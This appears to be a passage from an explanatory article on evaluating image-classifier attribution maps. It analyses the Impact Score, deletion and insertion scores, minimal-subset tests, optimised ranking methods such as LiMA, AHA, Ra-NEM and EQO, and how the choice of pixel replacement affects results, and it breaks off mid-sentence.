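Removing the highlighted region lowered the network's confidence in "teapot" by 35 percentage points and in "Norfolk terrier" by only 2, yet the Impact Score counts only the terrier case. Lin defends this result in the 2020 thesis. Deletion scores track only the confidence in the original class. When two classes are close, the feature that separates them may be small and change the confidence very little, but still determine the decision. A measure based on confidence alone would give a method almost no credit for finding that feature.

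The terriers fit this argument well, because the main visible difference between the two breeds is that a Norfolk terrier's ears fold over and a Norwich terrier's stand up. A method that marks the ears deserves credit. However, the network was nearly undecided between them to begin with, so hiding a piece of lawn might also have changed its decision, and that change would count the same way in the score.

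The effect of the halving condition depends on the number of classes. With two classes, the winner always has at least 50%, so it can't lose half its confidence and still win, except in an exact tie. The ordinary and strict scores are then practically the same. With many classes, the decision can stay the same after a large loss of confidence if the lost confidence is spread over enough other classes. If the top class keeps its place with confidence $z'$, no other class exceeds $z'$, so the remaining $1-z'$ must be spread over at least $(1-z')/z'$ other classes. For example, if a class wins with 20%, at least four others share the rest.

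### The experiment on 410 photographs

Lin and colleagues used ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection that researchers commonly use to train and test classifiers. They took 410 images, all of which the network classified correctly. The results therefore don't cover explanations of ordinary mistakes, which are often the ones a developer needs most. (The paper's other experiment concerns mistakes that adversarial patches cause.)

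All the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 410, which makes it possible to work out the counts:

| Method | Impact Score | Strict Impact Score | Images with a changed decision | Images with halved confidence only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38.05% | 35.12% | 144 | 12 | 156 |
| SHAP | 44.15% | 40.24% | 165 | 16 | 181 |
| Expected Gradients | 51.22% | 47.80% | 196 | 14 | 210 |
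| GSInquire | 76.10% | 50.73% | 208 | 104 | 312 |

The methods rank in the same order on both scores, but none did well in absolute terms. Removing GSInquire's regions left the model's decision unchanged on 202 of the 410 photographs, and removing LIME's left it unchanged on 266.

A method can mark the right place even if removing the region leaves the decision unchanged. The region may have been too small, or the rest of the picture may have contained enough evidence for the same answer, as when a photograph shows two herons and the method marks one. Lin and colleagues show one image on which none of the four methods' regions changed the decision. On another, removing the regions from Expected Gradients and GSInquire changed it, while removing SHAP's region made the network more confident in its original answer. That result is stronger evidence against SHAP's explanation, because SHAP had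 marked the region as important evidence for that answer.

Lin and colleagues say Expected Gradients did better than SHAP because it combines ideas from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, because it included neither Integrated Gradients nor SmoothGrad, and Expected Gradients differs from the proxy version of SHAP in other ways, such as its use of the network's gradients.

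### Where GSInquire's lead comes from

The paper's abstract gives only the ordinary scores, on which GSInquire leads Expected Gradients by 25 percentage points, or 102 images. Halved confidence accounts for 90 of those images and changed decisions for only 12. Lin and colleagues call the improvement in changed decisions "significant but less drastic".

Twelve images out of 410 is a lead of 2.9 points, which could easily be chance. If the experimenters had tested the two methods on separate random samples of 410 images, the standard error of the difference would be

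$$\sqrt{\frac{0.507\times0.493}{410}+\frac{0.478\times0.522}{410}}\approx0.035,$$

or 3.5 points, which is more than the lead itself.

Both methods explained the same photographs, so a more sensitive comparison can use only the images on which one method's region changed the decision and the other's did not. Let $b$ be the number on which only GSInquire succeeded and $c$ the number on which only Expected Gradients did. Then $b-c=12$, and if the methods were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of about $\sqrt{b+c}$. GSInquire's lead is at least twice that size only if $b+c$ is 36 or less, meaning that the methods disagreed on fewer than a tenth of the images. Lin and colleagues don't report $b$ and $c$. If the two methods' successes were unrelated, $b+c$ would be about 205, and chance would typically produce a difference of about 14 images.

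Some of the other gaps are less likely to be due to chance. By the rough calculation for separate samples, Expected Gradients' 52-image lead over LIME in changed decisions is nearly four standard errors. Its 31-image lead over SHAP is a little over two, and SHAP's 21-image lead over LIME is about one and a half. These figures assume the 410 images are a random sample, but Lin and colleagues don't explain how they chose them.

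GSInquire leads on the ordinary score by almost eight standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation for why removing its regions had a different effect from removing the other methods' regions. On 104 photographs, the network ended with at most 50% confidence in its original answer but still ranked that answer first.

One possible reason is that GSInquire found evidence that supports the original class without counting against any particular rival. If the network relies on a fire engine's ladder, hiding the ladder might make "fire engine" much less likely without making the vehicle look like anything else. Another possible reason is that removing GSInquire's regions damaged the images as a whole, leaving the network with low confidence in every class. This could happen if the regions were large, or if the replacement values made the images unlike the network's training images.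 The two scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The size of the removed region

Lin and colleagues define the altered image only as $x'=x-c$. They don't state how they cut each map down to a region, how large the regions were, or what they put in the gaps. What fills the gaps can affect the result. Literal subtraction would leave zeros, which mean black if the network takes raw pixel values, but the average colour if the software first subtracts the dataset's average from every image, as is common.

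Region size is a bigger problem because the Impact Score doesn't penalize marking too much. A method that marked the whole photograph every time would score close to 100% without explaining anything. After removal, the network would receive the same blank image in every test and assign it the same class, so its decision would change on every photograph except those it had already assigned to that class.

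The size of the highlighted region can also affect the score when the regions look reasonable. With the same attribution map, the heron photograph counts towards the score if the tester's cut-off includes the whole bird, but not if it includes only the beak. Over 410 photographs, this difference in cut-off could give one method two very different Impact Scores.

The regions would not automatically be equal in size, since only GSInquire outputs regions directly and the tester must choose a cut-off for the other three methods. If GSInquire's regions were larger on average, their size could explain part of its lead, but Lin and colleagues published nothing that would confirm this or rule it out. The shape of the regions may also matter. LIME's superpixels hide connected pieces of an object, whereas the top-scoring pixels of Expected Gradients may be scattered over the picture, leaving much of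 the object visible between them.

A tester can deal with most of this by having every method mark the same share of the image, and by also removing random regions of that size. Suppose removing a random 10% of the image changed the decision on 8% of photographs, and removing a random 40% changed it on 45%. A strict score of 51% would then be far better than chance for a method that marked 10% of each image, but only slightly better for one that marked 40%. Lin and colleagues report no comparison with random regions, so nobody can tell how much of any method's score came from marking the right place.

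### GSInquire's developers and its use in medicine

All six people who wrote the 2019 paper list DarwinAI, the company that developed GSInquire, as an affiliation. Two of them, Alexander Wong and Mohammad Javad Shafiee, also co-wrote *FermiNets*, which the paper cites for GSInquire. Three more of the six helped with the experiments in *FermiNets*, according to its acknowledgements.

Researchers often test their own methods against others, and that doesn't make the results wrong, but outsiders can't repeat this comparison because they have neither GSInquire's algorithm nor the rule for choosing the regions. The paper's numbers also contain an error somewhere. In the experiment with adversarial patches, nearly all the strict scores are slightly higher than the ordinary ones, which is impossible under the definitions.

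Researchers have relied on GSInquire's explanations to check medical classifiers, so the quality of those explanations matters. Wang and colleagues found that GSInquire marked mainly areas of the lungs when it explained COVID-Net's decisions about chest X-rays. They concluded that COVID-Net was not relying on imaging artefacts or symbols embedded in the X-rays.

Even a perfect Impact Score would not justify that conclusion, because the score measures only whether the marked region matters to the network, not whether the rest of the image matters too. Suppose a network uses both the lungs and a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. If hiding the lungs halved its confidence every time, a method that marked only the lungs would score 100% while missing the label. To find out whether the network uses the label, an experimenter would have to remove it and see whether the output changes.

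### The 2020 thesis

Lin extended the comparison in a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. According to its statement of contributions, Lin did 90% of the data collection and analysis for the 2019 paper. The thesis nevertheless leaves out GSInquire.

Lin required public code because rebuilding a method from its description is slow and error-prone. The proprietary GSInquire could hardly have met that condition. Lin used LIME as a baseline because it was simple and popular, and chose SHAP partly because earlier work had presented it as generalising several other methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation. Expected Gradients represented the gradient-based methods because its developers had reported that it outperformed Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. As a result, neither the paper nor the thesis gives an Impact Score for Grad-CAM.

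The thesis applies the test to speech and text as well as images. In the speech task, a network identifies a spoken keyword in a short recording. Software first converts the sound into a grid that shows how its frequencies change over time, so a method can mark a region of it much as it would in a photograph. In the text task, a network classifies the sentiment of a passage. The critical region is a set of words, which the experimenter replaces with others.

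The test leaves the network unchanged. Some researchers instead retrain it on the altered inputs, so that such inputs are no longer outside its training data. Lin objects that a retrained network behaves differently, so its responses don't show how the original network made its decisions.

Lin concludes in the thesis that all three methods could be improved considerably, and found that even the newest methods did not give consistently better results across the three kinds of data and the different test conditions. The 2019 experiment's ranking of Expected Gradients above SHAP and SHAP above LIME is therefore a poor guide to how the methods would perform on another task. It is unclear whether the thesis and the paper used the same image classifier, because Lin names ResNet-34 in one chapter and ResNet-50 in another.

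### The same score on credit applications

The Impact Score doesn't require images. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) used it to test explanations of credit decisions. TrustyAI is an open-source library for explaining automated decisions, and it includes a modified version of LIME. One change lets LIME work without the model's training data, which a company may no longer have, or may never have had if its system follows hand-written rules.

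Geada and colleagues used data from 10,459 applications by homeowners for credit secured on their homes. Each application had 23 numerical features, and a neural network predicted whether the applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The researchers compared their version of LIME with two settings of the original software. For each application in the test set, they removed the features that a method ranked highest, starting with one and going up to ten. They stopped at ten because they did not expect any system to work reliably with more than half of its inputs missing.

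This design solves the size problem by removing the same number of features for every method at each step. It also shows whether a method's lead depends on a particular cut-off. TrustyAI's version scored higher than both settings of the original at all ten sizes. If the "score" in the formula was the probability of the predicted outcome, the halving condition should have added almost nothing, because the network chose between only two outcomes. The results would then be effectively strict Impact Scores. Geada and colleagues don't state what value they used in place of a removed feature, so that uncertainty remains.

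They ran the whole experiment ten times and averaged the results, which is sensible because LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction. Their version reached 72% on an index of how stable a feature's score is between runs, compared with 63% and 65% for the original. Lin and colleagues give one figure per method for the 410 photographs and no measure of how much it would vary between runs of LIME.

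Geada and colleagues were also testing their own method, but they published instructions for repeating their experiments. They compared the two versions of LIME on other measures, including correlation with exact Shapley values, using nine combinations of datasets and models. They recorded running time separately. TrustyAI's version did better in 36 of 63 comparisons, a much narrower advantage than on the Impact Score, where it led at every size.

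## Deletion and insertion scores for a whole ranking of pixels

An Impact Score depends on the size of the region the tester removes. Deletion and insertion scores avoid choosing a size by testing the map's whole ranking of pixels. For the deletion score, the tester removes pixels in steps, from highest-scoring to lowest, and records the model's output after each step. The area under the resulting curve summarises the ranking's performance across all sizes.

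The curve can also show changes that a test with a single region size would miss. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared three attribution methods this way on two networks. Removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients made the output fall by far the fastest at first, but the output then levelled off. A test that removed only a small region would have shown only the steep drop.

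### From pixel flipping to RISE

The oldest version of the test is pixel flipping. According to *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), the name comes from early experiments that inverted pixels one at a time in small images of handwritten digits, where nearly every pixel is black or white. Pixels in a colour photograph have no obvious opposite, and changing a single one rarely affects the classifier's decision.

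Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted the test to photographs. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the square that the map ranked highest, and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. If $f(x^{(k)})$ is the model's score for its original class after $k$ squares, their measure is the area over the curve, averaged over all images:

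$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\bigr],\qquad L=100.$$

The area above the curve is larger when the classifier's score falls faster. Five researchers used 5,040 images from each of three collections to compare layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), plain gradients and deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation. LRP did best on all three. All five had also co-written the paper that introduced LRP.

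They also removed squares in random order, which shows whether a map is better than no map. On one collection of scenes, the gradient maps did worse than the random order. Samek and colleagues suggest this happened because the network had been trained on a different collection, which made its gradients unreliable on these photographs.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave the test its current form in *RISE*. They kept removing pixels until none were left and called the area under the class-probability curve the deletion score. They also added an insertion score, for which the tester starts with an image that contains almost no information and restores the pixels in order of importance. They set deleted pixels to a constant value but started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, because pieces of a photograph on a plain background can form misleading shapes, such as an oval that might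 look like a balloon.

A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, Grad-CAM 0.123 and 0.677, and occlusion 0.142 and 0.662. RISE also led on VGG16, an older network, but its deletion score was only 0.003 lower than LIME's and varied by almost that much between runs. On ResNet-50, RISE used 8,000 masked copies of each image while LIME used 1,000, so part of RISE's lead may come from the extra computation.

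### Calculating both scores

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write both scores as simple averages. Let $x$ be an image with $N$ pixels and $x'$ the replacement image. Let $m_k$ be a mask that is 1 at the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel, and $f_c$ the probability of the class that the model first chose. Then

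$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c\bigl(x\odot(1-m_k)+x'\odot m_k\bigr),$$

$$\mathrm{Ins}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c\bigl(x\odot m_k+x'\odot(1-m_k)\bigr).$$

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so testers normally change many pixels per step.

Suppose a heron fills most of a photograph, and the tester divides the picture into five regions of equal size: head, neck, body, legs and reeds. Map A ranks the regions in that order. Map B ranks the reeds first and is otherwise the same. The model's confidence in "heron" is 90% for the full picture and 5% for a blank one. The table gives the confidence after each step.

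| Regions removed or restored | Map A, deletion | Map A, insertion | Map B, deletion | Map B, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 85% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 80% | 28% | 65% |
| 4 | 5% | 85% | 7% | 85% |
| 5 | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| **Score (average)** | **0.20** | **0.72** | **0.34** | **0.59** |

Map A is better on both scores because map B's first step, removing or restoring the reeds, barely changes the model's output. Only the order of the regions affects the scores, so map A would score the same whether it gave the head and neck values of 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50.

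The tester can also remove the least important pixels first. A good map then keeps the confidence high for as long as possible. With map A, the confidence would go from 90% to 85%, 80%, 60%, 45% and 5%. These are the insertion values in reverse, because removing everything except the head leaves the same picture as restoring only the head. Removal in reverse order is therefore practically the same test as insertion if the tester uses the same replacement values and goes through the whole image. Gevaert and colleagues stop after 15% of the pixels, so their insertion test covers only the top of the ranking and their reverse removal test covers only the bottom.

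### Counting pixels until the decision changes

Because deletion and insertion scores follow only the original class, they can miss a change of decision. Gevaert and colleagues therefore proposed a minimal-subset test, which records the smallest number of top-ranked pixels whose removal changes the decision:

$$\mathrm{MS}_{\mathrm{Del}}=\min\bigl\{k:\ \arg\max_c f_c(x^{(k)})\neq\arg\max_c f_c(x)\bigr\},$$

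where $x^{(k)}$ is the image without its $k$ highest-ranked pixels. A low number is good. In the insertion version, the tester counts how many pixels it takes to bring the original decision back.

This test and the deletion score can rank two maps in opposite orders. In the previous section, the network barely distinguished a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier. Suppose we divide a close-up of that Norfolk terrier into five equal regions, and one map ranks the region with the ears first while the other ranks it last.

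| Regions removed | Ears first: "Norfolk terrier" | Ears first: strongest other class | Ears last: "Norfolk terrier" | Ears last: strongest other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 49% | 30% | 22% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 28% | 45% | 12% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 7% | 9% |
| 5 | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

The ears-last map has the better (lower) deletion score, 0.14 compared with 0.25 for the ears-first map. The ears-first map does better in the minimal-subset test, where it needs one region to change the decision and the ears-last map needs four. Both maps start with regions that affect the classification, since the network uses the ears to tell the two breeds apart and the other regions to classify the image as a terrier.

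### Why one score is not enough

Deletion and insertion scores can also rank methods differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) introduced HSIC attribution, which hides random parts of an image and measures how strongly the model's output statistically depends on whether each region is visible. HSIC attribution dominated on deletion, while RISE did best on insertion. The paper explains this difference by the sharpness of the maps. A map that picks out a few decisive spots makes the model's confidence fall quickly during deletion. Insertion builds up the picture from nothing, so a more spread-out map does better because it also brings in useful secondary detail.

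The paper favours deletion because its early steps stay close to the original photograph, whereas insertion starts from an image that looks nothing like a photograph. But the deletion score alone can be misleading. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) compared methods on ImageNet using VGG16 and ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score on both models, at 0.039 and 0.065, but also the worst insertion score, at 0.098 and 0.154. This is probably because its top-ranked pixels are scattered. Removing scattered pixels can quickly disrupt a picture, but restoring them doesn't produce anything recognisable.

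Some researchers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. The resulting single number makes methods easier to rank, but a very good result on one score can hide a poor result on the other.

### Searching for a ranking that scores well

If a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score, a method can search for such maps directly. Trying every order of the regions is impossible, because even 49 regions have more than $10^{62}$ orders.

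*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents LiMA, a greedy search that usually divides the image into 49 superpixels. At each step it tries every remaining superpixel and adds the one that most improves an objective with four terms. The two terms with the largest weights resemble the insertion and deletion scores. One rewards a selection that, shown alone, still produces the model's internal response for the class, and the other rewards a selection whose removal destroys that response. The remaining terms penalize uncertain predictions and redundant regions.

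LiMA also builds the ranking from the bottom. After each addition at the top, it puts one of the least promising candidates at the bottom. This reduces the number of candidates it has to evaluate from 1,225 to 805.

Chen and colleagues tested LiMA on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per model. These are the results for ResNet-101, a convolutional network:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Forward passes per image |
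|---|---|---|---|
| LiMA | 0.057 | 0.654 | 1,660 |
| RISE | 0.110 | 0.492 | 500 |
| HSIC attribution | 0.087 | 0.445 | 500 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.194 | 0.288 | 1,000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.052 | 0.148 | 80, plus 80 backward passes |

LiMA had by far the highest insertion score, and only Integrated Gradients had a lower deletion score. On ViT-L, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches), LiMA scored 0.099 on deletion and 0.741 on insertion, compared with 0.195 and 0.618 for RISE.

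LiMA had more than three times as many model runs as RISE in the comparison. *Less is More* reports these counts but doesn't show how RISE would do with 1,660 runs. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) also reports how many runs each search needs, including those that produce its starting point but not those that calculate the scores.

LiMA did less well on μFidelity, which its search did not target. μFidelity is the correlation between the importance of removed regions and the resulting fall in the output. On ResNet-101, LiMA scored 0.42, behind HSIC attribution at 0.58 and even the plain gradient at 0.46. Chen and colleagues object that a network's output need not be the sum of the contributions of image regions, so μFidelity may not fully capture a map's quality. The objection is fair, but μFidelity also uses the values in the map, which deletion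 and insertion ignore. LiMA's search only orders the regions, and the method assigns their values afterwards.

### Learning to rank

A search has to start again for every image. Schinagl and colleagues instead trained a second network, AHA, to produce maps with good scores. The main obstacle is that sorting has no useful gradient: a small change in a pixel's value usually leaves the order as it was, and occasionally swaps two pixels. They replaced the sort with a soft version in which each region can partly occupy several ranks. The scores then change smoothly, and training can minimise

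$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{Del}_{\mathrm{soft}}-\mathrm{Ins}_{\mathrm{soft}}.$$

AHA's maps give each pixel its own score, but during training the researchers averaged the scores over squares 8 to 32 pixels wide and varied the grid at random. They warn that optimising pixel by pixel could exploit fine artefacts that happen to affect one particular network.

They evaluated AHA on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaging over three replacement images. For a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, the results were:

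| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |

TIS removes sets of image patches and records the effect. MDA searches for the best order of patches separately for each image. AHA roughly matched both in a small fraction of the time, although TIS had a clearly higher insertion score. AHA overtook TIS on this model only with the refinement steps, which adjust the explaining network to each image. On a related model with larger patches, TIS still scored very slightly higher on insertion after refinement.

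In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) found a simpler way to train on the area under the curve. Their method, Ra-NEM, draws a random number $k$, keeps only the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, and adjusts the explaining network to raise the original class's probability. Every $k$ is equally likely, so the average probability over many draws is the insertion score, and training never has to compute a whole curve.

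Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494 across four classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.390 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. The closest competitor, IBA, averaged 0.455, but only over the three convolutional networks. Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds per image, while RISE took 12.8 seconds.

Ra-NEM did well on average, coming first on ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, but it came only fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect that this is because Ra-NEM predicts a map from what it learned in training and, unlike most of the other methods, doesn't check it against the classifier's output for the new image, so it sometimes marks the wrong area.

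Ra-NEM also did well on the minimal-subset test. On ResNet-50, changing the decision required removing 16.8% of the image on average, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients. On ConvNeXt, the figures were 21.2%, 43.8% and 53.2%. Ra-NEM was not trained on changes of decision, so this result is useful extra evidence, but the test removes pixels in much the same way as the training did.

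All of these methods produce a single ranking, whose top regions may not be the best set at every size. Suppose the head is the most informative region of the heron photograph, but the body and legs are the most informative pair. A ranking that starts with the head can't also have the body and legs as its first two regions. Møller and colleagues proved that the ranking with the best area under the curve is also best at every size if each best set contains the next smaller best set. They concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many models. When it fails, the area is a compromise between sizes, and the tester can't rely on the map with the best score to show the best small region.

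### High scores through rerouted processing

Optimising a score can also reveal its flaws. Zhang and McMillan built EQO, a method that optimises the insertion curve as directly as possible. For each image, it finds five nested soft masks, which replace between 10% and 90% of the picture, and averages them into a map. They then examined what happened inside the network when it classified the partly restored images.

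On 3,000 ImageNet images, EQO got the highest insertion scores, 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best established methods. However, its maps consisted of small, scattered fragments.

To find out whether the network still recognised the images in the usual way, the researchers identified the channels behind its original decision. They took the complete photograph and switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the confidence most, until the confidence had halved. They kept those channels switched off, repeated the insertion test, and calculated the share of the score that survived:

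$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Ins}\ \text{with the channels switched off}}{\mathrm{Ins}\ \text{with the network intact}}.$$

If the restored pixels work through the channels that supported the original decision, $\rho$ should be low. It was 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.82 on ResNet-50 for EQO, and between 0.33 and 0.46 for the other methods. Switching off the same number of random channels left almost all of the score intact for every method, so the number of missing channels doesn't explain the difference. EQO's pixels led the network to the right answer largely through channels it had not depended on for the original photograph. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting.

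In another test, they started with a completely black image and used EQO to try to make the network predict each of the 999 classes it had not originally assigned to that image. EQO could only replace black with another uniform colour in selected places. It succeeded for 95% of the classes on VGG16 and 97% on ResNet-50. The mask itself must have formed a pattern that the network classified as the requested class. If a method can draw such patterns, a high insertion score does not show that the highlighted pixels contained evidence from the photograph.

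The researchers then restricted the optimisation with a filter, ClipGrad. Its strictest version blocks any step that would push a unit's activity further from its value on the original photograph. A looser version blocks only increases in units that were inactive on that photograph.

| Method | Network | Insertion | Deletion | Share surviving ($\rho$) | Black-image successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
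| EQO without a filter | VGG16 | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.79 | 94.7% |
| EQO, strict filter | VGG16 | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| EQO, loose filter | VGG16 | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.42 | 0.1% |
| EQO without a filter | ResNet-50 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.82 | 97.1% |
| EQO, strict filter | ResNet-50 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.42 | 0.1% |
| EQO, loose filter | ResNet-50 | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.46 | 0.1% |

Even with a filter, EQO had higher insertion scores than all the established methods. But the filter removed most of its original lead, which suggests that the lead came mainly from rerouting.

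### What defenders of the scores can answer

EQO's deletion scores of 0.185 and 0.207 were the worst in the ImageNet comparison, so a tester who looked at both the insertion and deletion scores would have been suspicious. But ranking the methods only by the difference between the two scores still puts EQO first. Its insertion score minus its deletion score is 0.54 on VGG16 and 0.64 on ResNet-50, higher than for any other method, with or without a filter.

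The finding also does little to undermine earlier comparisons of methods such as RISE and Grad-CAM. These methods don't optimise the insertion curve, and their scores fell sharply when the researchers switched off the relevant channels. The problem arises when a method optimises the score that testers use to judge it.

AHA and Ra-NEM do that too, but with some protection. AHA trains on both scores and on whole squares of pixels, and it penalises isolated peaks in the map. Møller and colleagues argue that Ra-NEM's results should generalise because its training uses three kinds of replacement values and random numbers of pixels. Varying the replacement values may not be enough, since EQO also changed the background colour at random during optimisation and still found its shortcuts. Zhang and McMillan did not test AHA, Ra-NEM or LiMA for rerouting, so it is unknown how much of these methods'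 scores would remain under the channel test.

EQO's defenders can question the channel test too. Every partly restored image changes the network's internal activity somewhat, and nobody has established how much change makes an explanation wrong. Switching channels off can also put the network into an unnatural state. EQO stood out at all three layers of VGG16 that the researchers tested, whether they stopped removing channels early or late. But on a vision transformer, where they masked image patches instead of channels, the test did not distinguish EQO, which kept 45% of its score, from two established methods, which kept 47% and 46%. The evidence against EQO on that model comes mainly from the black-image test, in which it produced 99.5% of the requested classes, and from the larger changes in the network's internal activity.

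## What to put in place of removed pixels, and whether to retrain

Removing pixels can change a classifier's decision because evidence is lost or because the altered image looks unlike those the network was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the second effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network had not learned to use it in that form.

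Removing far fewer pixels can also do damage. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random squares of 16 by 16 pixels. ResNet-50 then classified a photograph of a flatworm as a "crossword puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Across ImageNet, its predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". When a quarter of the image was blacked out, most of the changed predictions were unrelated to the picture.

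Jain and colleagues then removed the top-ranked squares according to four rankings: LIME's for the ResNet-50 being tested, LIME's for a second network with the same design, LIME's for a network of another type, and a random one. All four changed the tested network's decisions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't show which explanation was better. LIME may be part of the reason, because it also covers parts of the image to compute its scores. When the researchers ran it with eight different covering colours, the resulting maps agreed with each other hardly more than random maps would.

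The arrangement of the removed pixels also matters. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that removing pixels lowers the model's output partly by isolating the remaining pixels and partly by taking away information. This fits the good deletion scores of Integrated Gradients, whose top-ranked pixels are scattered.

### What each replacement removes and adds

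No replacement value amounts to pure absence. Each one leaves something of the original behind, adds something new, or works only in special cases.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or average colour | All detail in the region | Hard edges, and a flat shape that shows exactly where the region was |
| Random noise | Most detail | Grainy texture that is rare in photographs |
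| Blur | Fine texture and sharp outlines | Colours and rough shapes, which may be enough to identify the object |
| Average of neighbouring pixels | Detail that the surroundings don't predict | A smooth patch in the colours of the surroundings |
| Content from an image generator | The original object, if the generator doesn't redraw it | New content, which may itself be evidence for a class |
| Pixels from a matching original | Only the difference between the two pictures | Nothing artificial, but a matching picture must exist |
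| Skipping patches in a transformer | Everything in the patch | A gap in the input, with no substitute pixels |

Image generators seem to be the most natural way to fill in removed pixels. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that masks and blur produce unrealistic pictures, which limits their value in fields where an altered image must be plausible. Medical researchers, for instance, have used generators to replace lesions with healthy-looking tissue.

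Filling removed areas with realistic generated content can still give the wrong test result. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A correct map marks the snow, so the tester removes it, but the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the picture. The classifier's decision doesn't change, so the correct map fails the test. When the tester later removes the dog, the generator may put snow there too, which adds evidence for "husky". Generated content is safer when the model doesn't rely on the background, but the tester usually doesn't know that in advance.

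*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) discusses the special case of images that have a paired source image, which most photographs lack. The tester can fill the removed region with the matching region from the source, and the result stays close to real data.

With a vision transformer, the tester can leave out patches of the image instead of filling them in, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer usually kept its original decision even with large parts of the image missing. When its decision changed, the new class was still related to the picture. The ranking test also worked as it should on this network. Removing patches in the order given by LIME's explanations for that same network changed decisions fastest, while removing them in random order changed few. This approach works only with transformers, and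 the tester can remove only whole patches.

### How the replacement changes the ranking

Picard and colleagues calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They then repeated the calculation with other replacements, including fixed colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images that kept only some of the original's spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a suitable one.

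This happens even with a model as simple as $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best deletion ranking sorts pixels by that product. For this model, gradient times input, occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients with a black reference all give this ranking. If the tester adds noise to a pixel, the output changes by $w_i$ times the noise, so the best ranking depends only on the weights, which the plain gradient and SmoothGrad return when they keep their signs.

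Suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.2 and weights 1 and 2. Setting them to zero lowers the output by 0.9 and 0.4, so the first pixel should rank first. Noise that darkens each pixel by 0.1 on average lowers the output by 0.1 and 0.2, so the second should. (The noise in Picard and colleagues' proof brightens pixels on average, which would strictly favour the smallest weights first. Their main point survives, since the order still depends on the weights alone.)

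Insertion scores gave a much more stable ranking on ResNet-50, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the score came from images unfamiliar to the network. They measured unfamiliarity as the distance, inside the network, to the nearest training image. Insertion may therefore favour whichever method gets the network back to familiar images fastest. Most of the deletion score came from more familiar images. Subtracting one score from the other didn't help, because the ranking still depended on the replacement.

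The researchers also compared how much information each replacement removed and how unfamiliar it made the image. The existing fixed replacements that removed more information also produced more unfamiliar images. As an alternative, they proposed computing a separate replacement image for each network. If $h(x)$ is the list of numbers entering the network's last layer, they look for

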